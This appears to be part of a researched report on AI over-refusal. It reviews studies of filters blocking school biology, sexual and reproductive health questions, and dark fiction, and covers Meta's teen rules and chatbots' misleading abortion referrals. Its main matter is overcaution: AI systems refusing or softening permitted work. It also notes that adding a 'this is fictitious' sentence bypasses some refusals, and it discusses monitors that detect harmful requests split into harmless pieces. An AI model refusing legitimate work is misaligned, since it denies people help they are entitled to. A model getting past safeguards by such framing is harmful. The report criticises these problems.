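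Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's filter had caused the refusals, partly because the questions looked nothing like weapons research and Opus 4.8 never took over. Both are probably explained by how the filter worked at launch. It was meant to cover almost all biology, and the researchers used Anthropic's API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled the switch to Opus 4.8, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also describes.

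A smaller test from June 2026 found the same problem in school science. The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, and Opus 4.8 blocked none. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. One of the biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes, which has no plausible connection to a weapon. Fable 5 answered every question on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. With only 15 questions per subject, the higher rate for school biology than for virology could be chance.

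These rates describe the filter before August. If the update cut refusals on MedQA by the same 85%, Fable 5 would now refuse about 2.6% of those questions. The reduction may be smaller for pharmacology, which is close to subjects the filter still covers.

The evidence about toxicology covers only two compounds, too few to establish a refusal rate. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about whether the nerve agent tabun has a detectable smell. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer, while Opus 4.5 and models from five other families correctly said that it does. People who design protective equipment or assess exposure may need this fact, and it seems unlikely to help anyone make the substance. Opus 4.6 also refused a question about a related compound when the prompt named it, but answered when the prompt gave its chemical structure,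 so the name probably triggered the refusal. None of these studies followed teachers, vaccine researchers or laboratory safety officers at work, so the effect on their jobs is largely unmeasured.

### Research tasks and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks closer to laboratory research. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, most with data files attached. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published studies. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46, called "Red-Team" tasks, look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. In one, the user wants to produce a protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

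The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

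The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the benchmark's design makes this result more likely. The Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. A careless attacker who used more explicit language would probably be refused more often. The Routine tasks also aren't all harmless, and Wintermute and colleagues say that an ideal agent might refuse some of them.

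They also found that models that refused more Routine tasks refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, and they take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation could equally arise because some developers are stricter about biology in general, regardless of what triggers their filters. The gap between the two sets of tasks is better evidence for the wording explanation, because a filter that detected the hazard would have refused the Red-Team tasks more often.

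More reasoning didn't clearly solve the problem. In a second version of the test, the agents judged whether each task should go ahead. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13% when they were simply told to do them. But GPT-5.5's refusals of Routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%. Asking it to think about biosecurity may have made it more likely to refuse tasks of any kind.

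Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both kinds of task. This matters to biologists because Fable passes their blocked requests to an Opus model. Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the exam questions that Fable 5 refused, so the switch works well for students, but it might also refuse a researcher's request. Opus 5, which has since replaced Opus 4.8 in this role, wasn't tested.

Matched prompts like those in OpenSafeIntent would show more clearly whether a model is responding to a prompt's wording or its danger. The FORTRESS benchmark (2025) contains expert-written harmful prompts on threats to national security and public safety, including chemical and biological weapons. ROK-FORTRESS (2026), a Korean and English version, has 1,235 harmful prompts, each paired with a benign one that shares its keywords. It measures the harm in a model's answers with checklists of up to seven yes-or-no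 items. Because it also covers subjects such as political violence, an overall score could fail to reflect how a model handles chemistry prompts.

Researchers don't always use matched prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) takes harmful prompts from FORTRESS but measures over-refusal with general collections such as OR-Bench, which show little about how a model treats chemists. For *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's experts wrote safe and dangerous questions about the same chemicals. Some questions required the model to recognise a substance from a drawing. The company reports that Nova 2.0 Lite handled the dangerous questions more safely than Nova Premier, but judging over-refusal also requires knowing how it handled the safe ones.

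### Can harmless pieces add up to a weapon?

Scientists who object to broad filters can point to the research that the best models might speed up. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which causes a deadly disease. A researcher using the public version, Fable 5.1, for this kind of defensive work would have their requests sent to an Opus model instead.

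A legitimate researcher may lose little if Opus 5.5 answers instead of Claude Mythos 5.2. On a later protein-design test described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. But a malicious user would also lose little, so most of the protection has to come from the filters on Opus, which can block legitimate researchers too.

The best argument for covering apparently harmless research is that someone could divide a weapons project, like a cyberattack, into small requests, each about a published method. The danger would come from choosing the right methods, combining them and fixing what goes wrong. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes.

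There is some evidence of such disguises. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN in September that Anthropic had reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning. In five cases described in detail, users had got around regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals.

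The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't be certain that they meant harm. Vaccine researchers also study how viruses spread and evade immunity, and someone in a restricted region might hide their location just to use the product. The cases show that some users conceal risky research, but not that anyone was assembling a weapon from harmless pieces. They also all involve advanced work, so they support caution about virology far better than they support blocking a question about giraffes, which Anthropic defended mainly as a tradeoff for launching early.

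Aggregation is also a reason to examine many requests together, because blocking every harmless piece would mean blocking most of biology. Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Splitting up a project gives a monitor more chances to flag it. If a monitor had a 2% chance of flagging each of 100 requests independently, it would flag at least one of them 87% of the time. But if the requests looked harmless, it would flag an honest biologist who sent 100 similar ones just as often, so someone would have to review the whole pattern before restricting the account.

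A chatbot's filter is also only one of the barriers to misuse. Wintermute and colleagues expect that any harmful project would need many exchanges with an AI system, alternating with results from a laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, and research institutions have biosafety committees. These checks reduce the need for a chatbot to block every piece of information that could contribute to harm, though they would protect less against a state that runs its own laboratories.

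## Sexual health, reproduction and sexuality

A crude filter treats embarrassing, politically contested and dangerous questions about sex alike. Explaining how a condom works, or why some antidepressants make it hard to reach orgasm, doesn't give anyone a new way to hurt people. That side effect is common, and it leads some patients to stop taking the drugs. Some sexual requests are dangerous, such as those for abuse material or help with grooming a child, and an assistant should refuse them whatever reason the user gives. Over-refusal happens when rules meant for such requests, or for pornography, also block health information.

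### How health questions trip other rules

Sexual medicine and pornography share much of their vocabulary. A woman asking about pain during sex, which can be a symptom of endometriosis or an infection, has to name the act and the place that hurts. Doctors can describe the same problem in Latin terms that rarely appear in pornography, but patients often know only the slang. A filter that reacts to wording would probably block patients more often than doctors.

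Requests that combine a child with a sexual subject trigger child-protection rules. That makes sense for stories and images, but children's medicine routinely involves both. A parent may ask about a rash on a toddler's genitals, a school nurse may be preparing a lesson on puberty, and a 13-year-old may want to know why her periods are irregular. Teenagers' questions about sexual orientation or gender can trigger the same rules, even though someone can wonder whether they are gay without asking about sex acts.

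Discussion of abortion is more likely to trigger rules about illegal activity or the sale of medicines. Fortune (2025) reports that Facebook suspended a Minnesota clinic's account after the clinic tried to turn a post about its services into an advertisement. The post included a photo of mifepristone, an abortion drug, but the clinic said it wasn't trying to sell the drug. The clinic won an appeal, lost the account again, and then got it back through a contact at Meta, Facebook's owner. In *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, Pinsof and York (2026) argue that merely discussing prescription medicines or abortion care can trigger such penalties on Meta's platforms. These cases concern posts, but a chatbot filter that reacted to the name of a drug could make the same mistake.

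Requests about a contested subject can also be dangerous. The attorney general of Texas alleges that a man used abortion drugs in 2025 to secretly poison his girlfriend and end her pregnancy. An assistant should refuse to explain how to give someone these drugs without their knowledge, but it should still answer a woman who asks how much bleeding is normal after taking them, since her question is about her own safety.

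### Counting the unanswered questions

In a 2026 study in *The Journal of Sexual Medicine*, Mondal and colleagues asked eight assistants the same 20 questions about sexual health. The Sexual Medicine Society of North America summarises the results in *Study Looks into Which Free AI Chatbots Can Be Trusted*. ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Perplexity answered every question. Microsoft's Copilot left two unanswered, Google's Gemini left three, and Krutrim, an Indian assistant, left 14. The summary gives no count for the eighth assistant, which it calls "Sonnet", also the name of a Claude model. The unanswered questions included some about orgasms.

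With only 20 questions, the difference between Copilot and Gemini could easily be chance, but Krutrim's result is too far from the others to dismiss. The perfect scores also don't rule out occasional refusals, since an assistant that declines 14% of similar questions would still answer all 20 about 5% of the time.

The researchers suspect that worries about AI sexual partners led companies to add content blocks to free public services. This is plausible, because a filter for erotic conversation could easily block a question about orgasms. But the count doesn't distinguish between filter blocks, model refusals and technical failures.

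Larger medical tests provide little evidence on this subject. Health-ORSC-Bench has no separate category for sexual health, and Gringras's results on medication abortion and hormone therapy are too limited to support a conclusion.

A count of skipped questions also misses answers that leave out the treatment. In *OpenBloom*, Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) use the term "safety washing" for a problem found in earlier research, where GPT's safety guardrails led it to avoid medicines backed by good evidence, making its advice medically inappropriate. If a woman asked about contraception and got only lifestyle advice, that would be a soft refusal, but an audit like Mondal's could record it as an answer.

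ChatGPT gave similarly thin answers on abortion for a short time in early December 2025. Mashable confirmed reports from abortion-rights advocates that the chatbot's answers about getting abortion pills by mail in Texas had become curt within the previous month. The answers described the subject as "risky" and "uncertain" and gave few details at first. Some uncertainty was justified because a new Texas law against mailing the pills conflicted with other states' laws protecting the doctors who send them. A better reply would have explained the conflict and what it meant for the patient. Mashable couldn't establish whether the new law or something else had caused the change.

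### Wrong answers and partisan referrals

An assistant can answer willingly and still mislead the user, as several investigations of abortion advice found. Between February and April 2026, journalists in Germany, Italy and Britain posed as three invented women with unplanned pregnancies and, as each woman, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven questions. Chernobylskaya's *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (2026) reports that the first answers in these 36 conversations were kind and mostly correct. But in 11 of the 12 German conversations, the chatbots listed the Catholic charity Caritas alongside other counselling centres. Women in Germany usually need a counselling certificate before an abortion, and Caritas stopped issuing them in 2002, so a woman who went there would have to book a second appointment elsewhere. openDemocracy's *AI, Abortions and India’s Cockroach Party* (2026) adds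 that all four chatbots promoted information from an anti-abortion counselling service. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* (2025) describes an earlier American test in which five chatbots sent users to an anti-abortion hotline that promotes an unproven way to reverse a medication abortion. The hotline appeared in 70% of responses, according to Gander Newsroom's *AI chatbots are spreading abortion misinformation to Michiganders* (2025).

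More refusals would be a poor remedy, because they would also remove the mostly correct first answers. Chatbots could keep Caritas on the list with a note that it doesn't issue the certificate, and could label an anti-abortion service as one. Even these changes will be controversial. InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026) reports that 68 members of the European Parliament questioned the European Commission about chatbots that recommend anti-abortion resources, and that ADF, a conservative Christian legal group, called this censorship. A company may be tempted to avoid the argument by having its chatbot say nothing about abortion.

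### Meta's guidelines for users under 18

Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers after a scandal over rules that were far too permissive. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that let the chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025) notes that Meta's legal and ethics teams had approved the guidelines. Meta said the examples were mistakes and removed them. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that the company also announced interim changes under which chatbots would stop discussing suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and romantic or sexualised subjects with teenagers, and would refer them to professional support instead.

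On 25 February 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones reported on newer, leaked guidelines for users under 18. Flanders quotes them at length in *Amid lawsuits, is Meta trying to protect minors from abortion content?*, written for the anti-abortion outlet Live Action. The guidelines bar content that describes or encourages sex acts, arousal or sexual pleasure. They also bar advice or opinions about sexual health, a category that includes puberty, menstruation, contraception, consent, abstinence, and the prevention of HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Chatbots may not teach teenagers how to use condoms or period products.

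The rules on abortion prohibit chatbots from giving information that would help a user obtain one, and the documents' example is "You can go to Planned Parenthood to get an abortion." Chatbots also may not give locations that could help, or say whether abortion is right or wrong. They could apparently still explain what an abortion is, so the rules are narrower than headlines about a ban on discussing abortion suggest. But a pregnant 16-year-old who already knows what an abortion is would mainly need to know where to get one.

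Meta told EWTN News that its chatbots give teenagers "factual information on sexual health but refrain from offering advice or opinions", and connect them with expert resources when appropriate. Quiñones also reports in *Meta blocks AI chatbot from discussing abortion with minors* that the company called claims of bias baseless, though that reply concerned its treatment of posts and advertisements. In the quoted statements, Meta defends the policy and doesn't deny that the documents are genuine.

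Facts and advice are hard to separate in health education. "Condoms reduce the risk of HIV" is a fact, and "you should use one" is advice. Instructions for putting on a condom correctly are factual, but the guidelines treat them as advice, even though a condom protects much less if used incorrectly. A rule against opinions could keep a chatbot neutral about abortion without banning instructions for using a tampon.

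Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that Meta offers teenagers extra resources on suicide and eating disorders but won't tell them where to learn more about safe abortion. Under the leaked rules, a pregnant teenager might not even get a phone number to call, as a suicidal teenager does when a conversation ends with a crisis referral.

Meta also has reasons for caution. Abortion laws differ between states, many parents want to handle these subjects themselves, and New Mexico has sued the company for allegedly failing to protect children from predators. Companies whose chatbots do answer such questions face criticism. *Read ChatGPT’s Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion* (Le Mahieu, 2025) attacked OpenAI because its chatbot gave abortion information to someone posing as a minor. But fear of such criticism can't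 explain why a chatbot would avoid practical advice about periods, which is far less controversial.

KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* repeats a warning from Mother Jones that the policy "may also inadvertently affect its content for adults". This could happen if training on the teenage rules made the model more cautious with everyone, or if Meta mistook adults for teenagers. There is little evidence of either so far. Meta AI answered all 20 of Mondal's questions, although the researchers may have asked them before the rules took effect.

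### When the system guesses the user's age

Teenagers need much of the information that Meta's guidelines restrict. They need to know about periods before their first one, and about contraception before they first have sex. Emergency contraception works only for a few days after sex, so a girl who has to wait for a school nurse's next visit may miss the chance to use it. Lessons on consent also protect children, because a child who has never learned what abuse is may struggle to recognise or report it.

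A single cutoff at 18 doesn't account for how much minors' needs change with age. In Britain, a 16-year-old can legally consent to sex and get contraception without a parent's knowledge, but a chatbot with one set of rules for minors would treat them like a ten-year-old. ChatGPT seems to have been less strict. Dotto (2026), in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*, describes it offering to help the 16-year-old in the journalists' test understand her situation, though its answer mixed real clinics with an anti-abortion service.

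Most users don't state their age, so a company has to rely on the birth date in their account, ask for proof, or estimate age from their behaviour. Estimates can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and a system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would give the teenage version to 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. The other ten minors would get the adult version. Adjusting the system to catch more of them would usually restrict more adults too.

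The errors may also affect the people who most need the information. A question about a first period suggests a young user, but it could come from a parent, a teacher or a nurse. An adult mistaken for a minor might be able to prove their age with an identity document, but someone asking about abortion where it is illegal has good reason not to attach their name to the question.

Much of this difficulty disappears if age limits apply to erotic material but not to health information. An assistant could then withhold erotic stories from anyone who might be 15 and still explain contraception to everyone. If it mistook an adult for a minor, the adult would lose access to erotic stories but not to medical advice. The assistant would still have to adapt its explanations to younger children and respond carefully when a child's question suggested abuse.

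### Chatbots built for sexual health

Some developers build chatbots specifically for sexual health, where they can expect questions that a general filter could flag. They usually start with an existing language model and add their own instructions and medical information. These additions can make clear that questions about desire or contraception are normal, but they don't generally remove a safety classifier that the model's provider runs separately.

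Flo Health built a chatbot for women using a sexual wellness programme in its app. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company chose the subject partly because it was a less risky topic than pregnancy. The team gave the model a persona, a medically checked knowledge base, and rules about medical content and tone. They then tested the chatbot on invented questions, had doctors try to make it fail, and released it to about 3% of eligible users.

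The users mostly asked about desire, arousal, relationships and contraception. Clinicians found inaccurate answers in 47 of 5,195 conversations (0.90%) and judged none likely to cause major harm. A chatbot can therefore discuss sexual pleasure with the public and make few medical errors, at least when clinicians supervise it closely.

The low error rate depends partly on what the chatbot declines to discuss. One rule covers symptoms and conditions outside the wellness programme. If a user asks how doctors diagnose endometriosis, the chatbot should say that it can only discuss the programme, and suggest a healthcare provider if she is worried. The developers give explaining the diagnosis as an example of a bad response. The approved reply is a soft refusal to a woman who wants to know why sex hurts. This limit may be sensible for a chatbot meant only to teach the programme, but clinicians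 rated the answers for accuracy, safety and bias, so a reply that followed the rule could pass without helping her.

Flo also used a second model, called the Critic, to flag bad answers for clinicians to review. In tests on prepared examples it caught 95.8% of the bad answers, and 84.2% of its flags were correct. If those tests contained equal numbers of good and bad answers, the share of good answers that it wrongly flagged was

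0.958 × (1 − 0.842) / 0.842 ≈ 0.18

At that rate, and with inaccuracies in only 0.9% of real conversations, about 95% of the Critic's flags would be false alarms. A company that let such a model block answers automatically would withhold nearly a fifth of the good ones. McGee and colleagues used it only to help choose conversations for review. They found that it also missed some real problems, so clinicians had to keep checking.

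*OpenBloom* describes a different approach, in which the user supplies an article about reproductive health and an OpenAI model summarises it and writes quiz questions. Because the model works from a given text, it has fewer choices to make about what to reveal. Hua and colleagues tested the tool with 34 participants, mostly American university students. The questions seldom offended anyone, but they mostly tested recall and did little to make people think about stigma. The paper also cites users of an earlier ChatGPT-based tool who found its content "sanitized" and remote from their communities' concerns.

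Other projects depend more on local knowledge. Hua and colleagues mention Nthabi, a chatbot in Lesotho that improved users' knowledge of family planning, and SnehAI, which offers young people in India anonymous advice in Hindi. A language-model chatbot in urban India did less well, giving women contraceptive advice that ignored their families' role in the decision. In *SARHAchat*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present a prototype for contraceptive counselling, developed at a nursing school in the United States. They built it because general systems often invent facts and lack specialist knowledge. A model with fewer restrictions would have the same accuracy problems.

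### People who have nobody else to ask

Many people ask a chatbot about sex because asking a person would be embarrassing or risky. Hua and colleagues cite research suggesting that unmarried women may avoid reproductive health services for fear of judgement, and that adolescents in Bangladesh valued chatbots because they didn't feel judged. Chernobylskaya interviewed Veronika, a 26-year-old German woman who had a supportive partner and family but still felt alone with the decision to end a pregnancy. Veronika turned to ChatGPT, which began by congratulating her.

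For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants liked the convenience, apparent privacy and human-like conversation, and often followed the advice. Yet many avoided asking about abortion, and some avoided sexual orientation or gender identity, because they feared harassment, stigma or prosecution. Kaleva and colleagues consider many of these fears reasonable, because the police can demand chat records from a company and American medical privacy law doesn't cover general chatbots. Refusal rates therefore miss people who are too afraid to ask, though 18 interviews are too few to establish how common this is.

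A refusal may be harder on someone who has overcome that fear. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed felt watched when a chatbot refused to discuss his drinking. A teenager who is refused an answer about being gay might conclude that the question was shameful, or that someone would find out. This is a guess based on a case about drinking, since neither study followed people after a refusal about sexual health.

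The effect of delay is easier to calculate for abortion. In Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem*, Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health and supports abortion rights, says that a woman in Louisiana, where abortion is banned, can still travel to Florida or Georgia before six weeks of pregnancy. Doctors count those weeks from the last period, so a woman with a regular 28-day cycle has about two weeks after missing a period to take a test, find a clinic and get there. If a vague or wrong answer delays her by three days, she loses about a fifth of that time. A woman who misses the limit may have no other option nearby, and travelling further takes money and time off work.

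Two American organisations that help people find abortion care or pills, Plan C and I Need an A, told Salon that they get visitors from ChatGPT. Rebecca Nall, founder of I Need an A, said that referrals from AI assistants had risen significantly over two years and that the answers were improving. She still recommends going straight to her site instead of asking a chatbot, but that advice only helps people who already know about the site.

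## Fiction with violent, sexual or otherwise dark themes

Crime novels depict murder without approving of it or teaching anyone how to commit it. A model may wrongly refuse to write a scene just because of its subject. Three requests a novelist might make illustrate when dark fiction is and isn't dangerous.

The first request is for a murder scene told from the killer's point of view. The writer needs the killer's resentment and excuses, and perhaps the odd things the killer notices during the act. The weapon can be a kitchen knife, which everyone knows can kill.

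The second is for help with a novel about an abusive marriage in which the husband gradually cuts his wife off from her friends and money. The book has to show how he controls her, but charities and newspapers describe the same behaviour, and some readers may recognise their own marriage in it.

The third request is for a scene in which a chemist makes a nerve agent, with the real ingredients, quantities and temperatures. Only this request carries uplift, because any reader could copy the steps and follow them, whether or not the novelist is honest. A simple test is to remove the characters and plot and check whether what remains would help a criminal.

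A safe completion works better for fiction than for most professional fields, where a vet who asks for a lethal dose, for example, needs the right number. A novelist can invent the number or leave it out. A scene about a chemist has to convey the character's fear and skill, and hardly any reader can check the chemistry.

### Refusals in story and game design

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on designing games and other interactive stories, including writing dialogue, inventing puzzles and drawing maps. The prompts were harmless, but some models refused some of them. GPT Image 2, an OpenAI image generator, wouldn't draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 blocked four prompts as "violative cyber content", and kept doing so over several attempts. Two of the four asked for puzzles, one for a system of rules and one for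 a plot.

Eleven of the text tasks that Fable 5 attempted had four prompts each, so it blocked at most one prompt in eleven. That is a nuisance for a game designer, but it is little evidence about dark fiction, because the computer security filter blocked the prompts. Puzzles may have triggered that filter because they often involve codes, locks and getting into places.

Some of the models' refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again or added a sentence saying the content was fictitious. Someone with bad intentions could easily add that sentence, so a safeguard that can be bypassed this way provides little protection. It may still block an honest designer who doesn't think to add it.

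Other models declined to make up details when the task was to invent them. Asked to continue a partly designed game, one replied that it didn't know of such a game and didn't want to make up details about the main character's childhood fear of bananas. That would have been a good answer to a factual question. Koenitz and colleagues solved the problem by telling the models to act as narrative designers.

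*MMDT* (2025), a broad safety test of models that handle both images and text, contains two stranger examples from Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. Neither prompt mentioned sex or suicide. When given a photo of two people and asked for a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse, the model replied that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. When asked instead for a story about one person who was good at maths and one who wasn't, it urged the user to seek help if they were considering suicide.

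Writers have also complained on OpenAI's forum. One post, *Improving Creative Writing Usability with Optional Tone Flexibility* (2026), asks for rough dialogue, metaphor and a suggestive atmosphere, and stresses that the user doesn't want explicit content. Such complaints show what annoys some writers, but not how often it happens.

### Softened villains

A model can also accept the request and write a weaker story. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models to play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model judged how well each performance matched the character and deducted points for inconsistencies. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

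In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers, Maeve and Erawan, meet. GLM-4.6, the model with the best score for villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threaten each other, which was just as hostile but lost the manipulation that made the characters frightening. A novelist writing about an abusive husband who manipulates patiently could have the same problem if the model only made him shout.

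Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for being honest and kind. This is plausible, but some of their own results don't fit it well. The largest drop in score comes between flawed heroes and egoists, and villains do only slightly worse than egoists. The penalties for individual traits are also puzzling. These are the average penalties for characters with five of the traits, where a higher number means a worse portrayal:

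| Trait | Moral paragons | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 3.17 | – | – |
| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Selfish | – | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Manipulative | – | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | – | 3.46 | 3.33 |

The models played loyal heroes worse than cruel villains, which safety training can't easily explain. Qwen3-Max had the lowest villain score, 2.33, although a related model, Qwen-Max, refused almost none of the hardest medical prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench. A model that rarely refuses may therefore still write poor villains. Deceitful characters may be harder to write because they have to say one thing and plan another. A comparison with human writers, or with the same models before safety training, would help show whether safety training is responsible.

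### Morals, happy endings and unfinished scenes

Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked for unrequested morals and softened language in 24 writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash. Half the sessions were about a serial killer, a narcissist or a virus, and the rest about harmless subjects such as making breakfast. In each session the user asked for a hero who realises that lying was the only way to save the day, and for a character's dialogue in slang. The three researchers judged the replies by majority vote.

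Gemini moralised in six of the 24 sessions (25%) and toned down the language in five (20.8%). It moralised in only one of the 12 sessions on dark subjects, compared with five of the 12 on harmless ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the model writes more briefly and cautiously about sensitive subjects, which leaves less room for moralising. However, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. In addition, half of the sessions were for folktales or children's books, which often have a moral.

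There is less evidence on forced happy endings. Koenitz and colleagues describe a prompt for an interactive story in which a flamingo and a turtle help a lonely child. Every path through the story ended happily, and the AI judges' criticism was that the player's choices made little difference. A happy ending suits this story, so the example is better evidence of formulaic plotting than of caution. A better test would ask for a tragedy and count how often the model rescued a character.

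A scene that breaks off halfway has sometimes been censored, because a safety classifier can stop an answer after the model has begun writing, but there are other causes. When Koenitz and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for complete games at its highest reasoning setting, it used its entire length allowance on thinking and produced nothing. A lower setting fixed the problem.

All these studies graded text and didn't follow writers through a project. Li and colleagues call for research on how such behaviour affects people who write with these models. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) did involve writers, but it explored refusal as a deliberate aid. Eight self-described creative writers tried a chatbot instructed to refuse their requests during planning, drafting and reviewing. Some writers may want a tool that makes them do the work themselves, but choosing such a tool is very different from having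 a filter block a request.

### What the providers' rules allow

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI promised to let people create with its models "without arbitrary restrictions". The 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, bars erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts. A rape scene in a serious novel could therefore be acceptable.

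The scope of the artistic exception is unclear. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write a version that isn't explicit. This safe completion means that being fiction isn't enough to qualify as art, but the document doesn't explain what would be enough. A forum thread titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* shows the frustration this can cause, though OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Only OpenAI can lift the rule, so a company that builds a novel-writing app on its models can't switch it off for its customers.

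Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists refusing to engage with fiction and moralising when nobody asked among the failures of an over-cautious model. It also says that when someone requests a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude must weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone will misuse the information. This applies to the nerve agent scene, but the killer's thoughts contain little to misuse. Anthropic is stricter about sex, and its September 2025 usage policy bars people from using Claude to produce sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts.

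OpenAI planned to relax its limits on sexual content for adults. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and responded to critics by saying that the company wasn't the world's moral police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). TechSpot reports that Altman said the mode would offer erotica to verified adults without becoming a porn generator. OpenAI missed its planned December 2025 launch and delayed the feature again in March 2026, saying that it had more important upgrades to work on (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

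Later that month the company shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the plan still had no launch date, and the limits on erotica remained in force (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). TechSpot contrasts OpenAI's approach with that of xAI's Grok, which has a looser "Spicy" mode.

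OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, mentions changes to some default behaviour but not to the rule on erotica. The delay to adult mode matters most to writers of romance and erotica, and makes little difference to someone writing a murder scene or a novel about abuse that doesn't need explicit sex.

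### Which reasons for caution apply to a novelist

Anyone can add "for my novel" to a harmful request, and such framing can change how models respond, as the changed introduction did in Linder and colleagues' password-file test. Models therefore have good reason to disregard the novel when judging the nerve agent scene. The other two requests would give someone lying about writing a novel nothing useful, so the risk of a false pretext is a poor reason to refuse them.

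A model also has to distinguish a character's intentions from the user's. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should refuse to help anyone who reveals a plan to commit a crime. In its example, the model shouldn't calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants to build one, but should do so for a user who only asks about the volume. A killer who narrates a novel may reveal such plans throughout, and a filter that doesn't separate the narrator from the user could attribute those plans to the user.

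Role-play carries a different risk, which is that someone who talks to a fictional lover or tormentor every night may come to treat the character as real, especially if they are lonely, young or unwell. This mostly doesn't apply to a novelist who asks for a chapter and then edits it, but it may apply to one who spends weeks talking to a character to work out how it speaks.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for teenagers. In a December 2025 update, it instructed its model to refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with users aged 13 to 17, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Because the rule is limited to immersive roleplay, it should still allow a 15-year-old's short story about a war. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teen version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, also avoids romantic language, and that the company enrols every user it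 detects as under 18. An adult novelist mistaken for a teenager could therefore lose help with a love scene.

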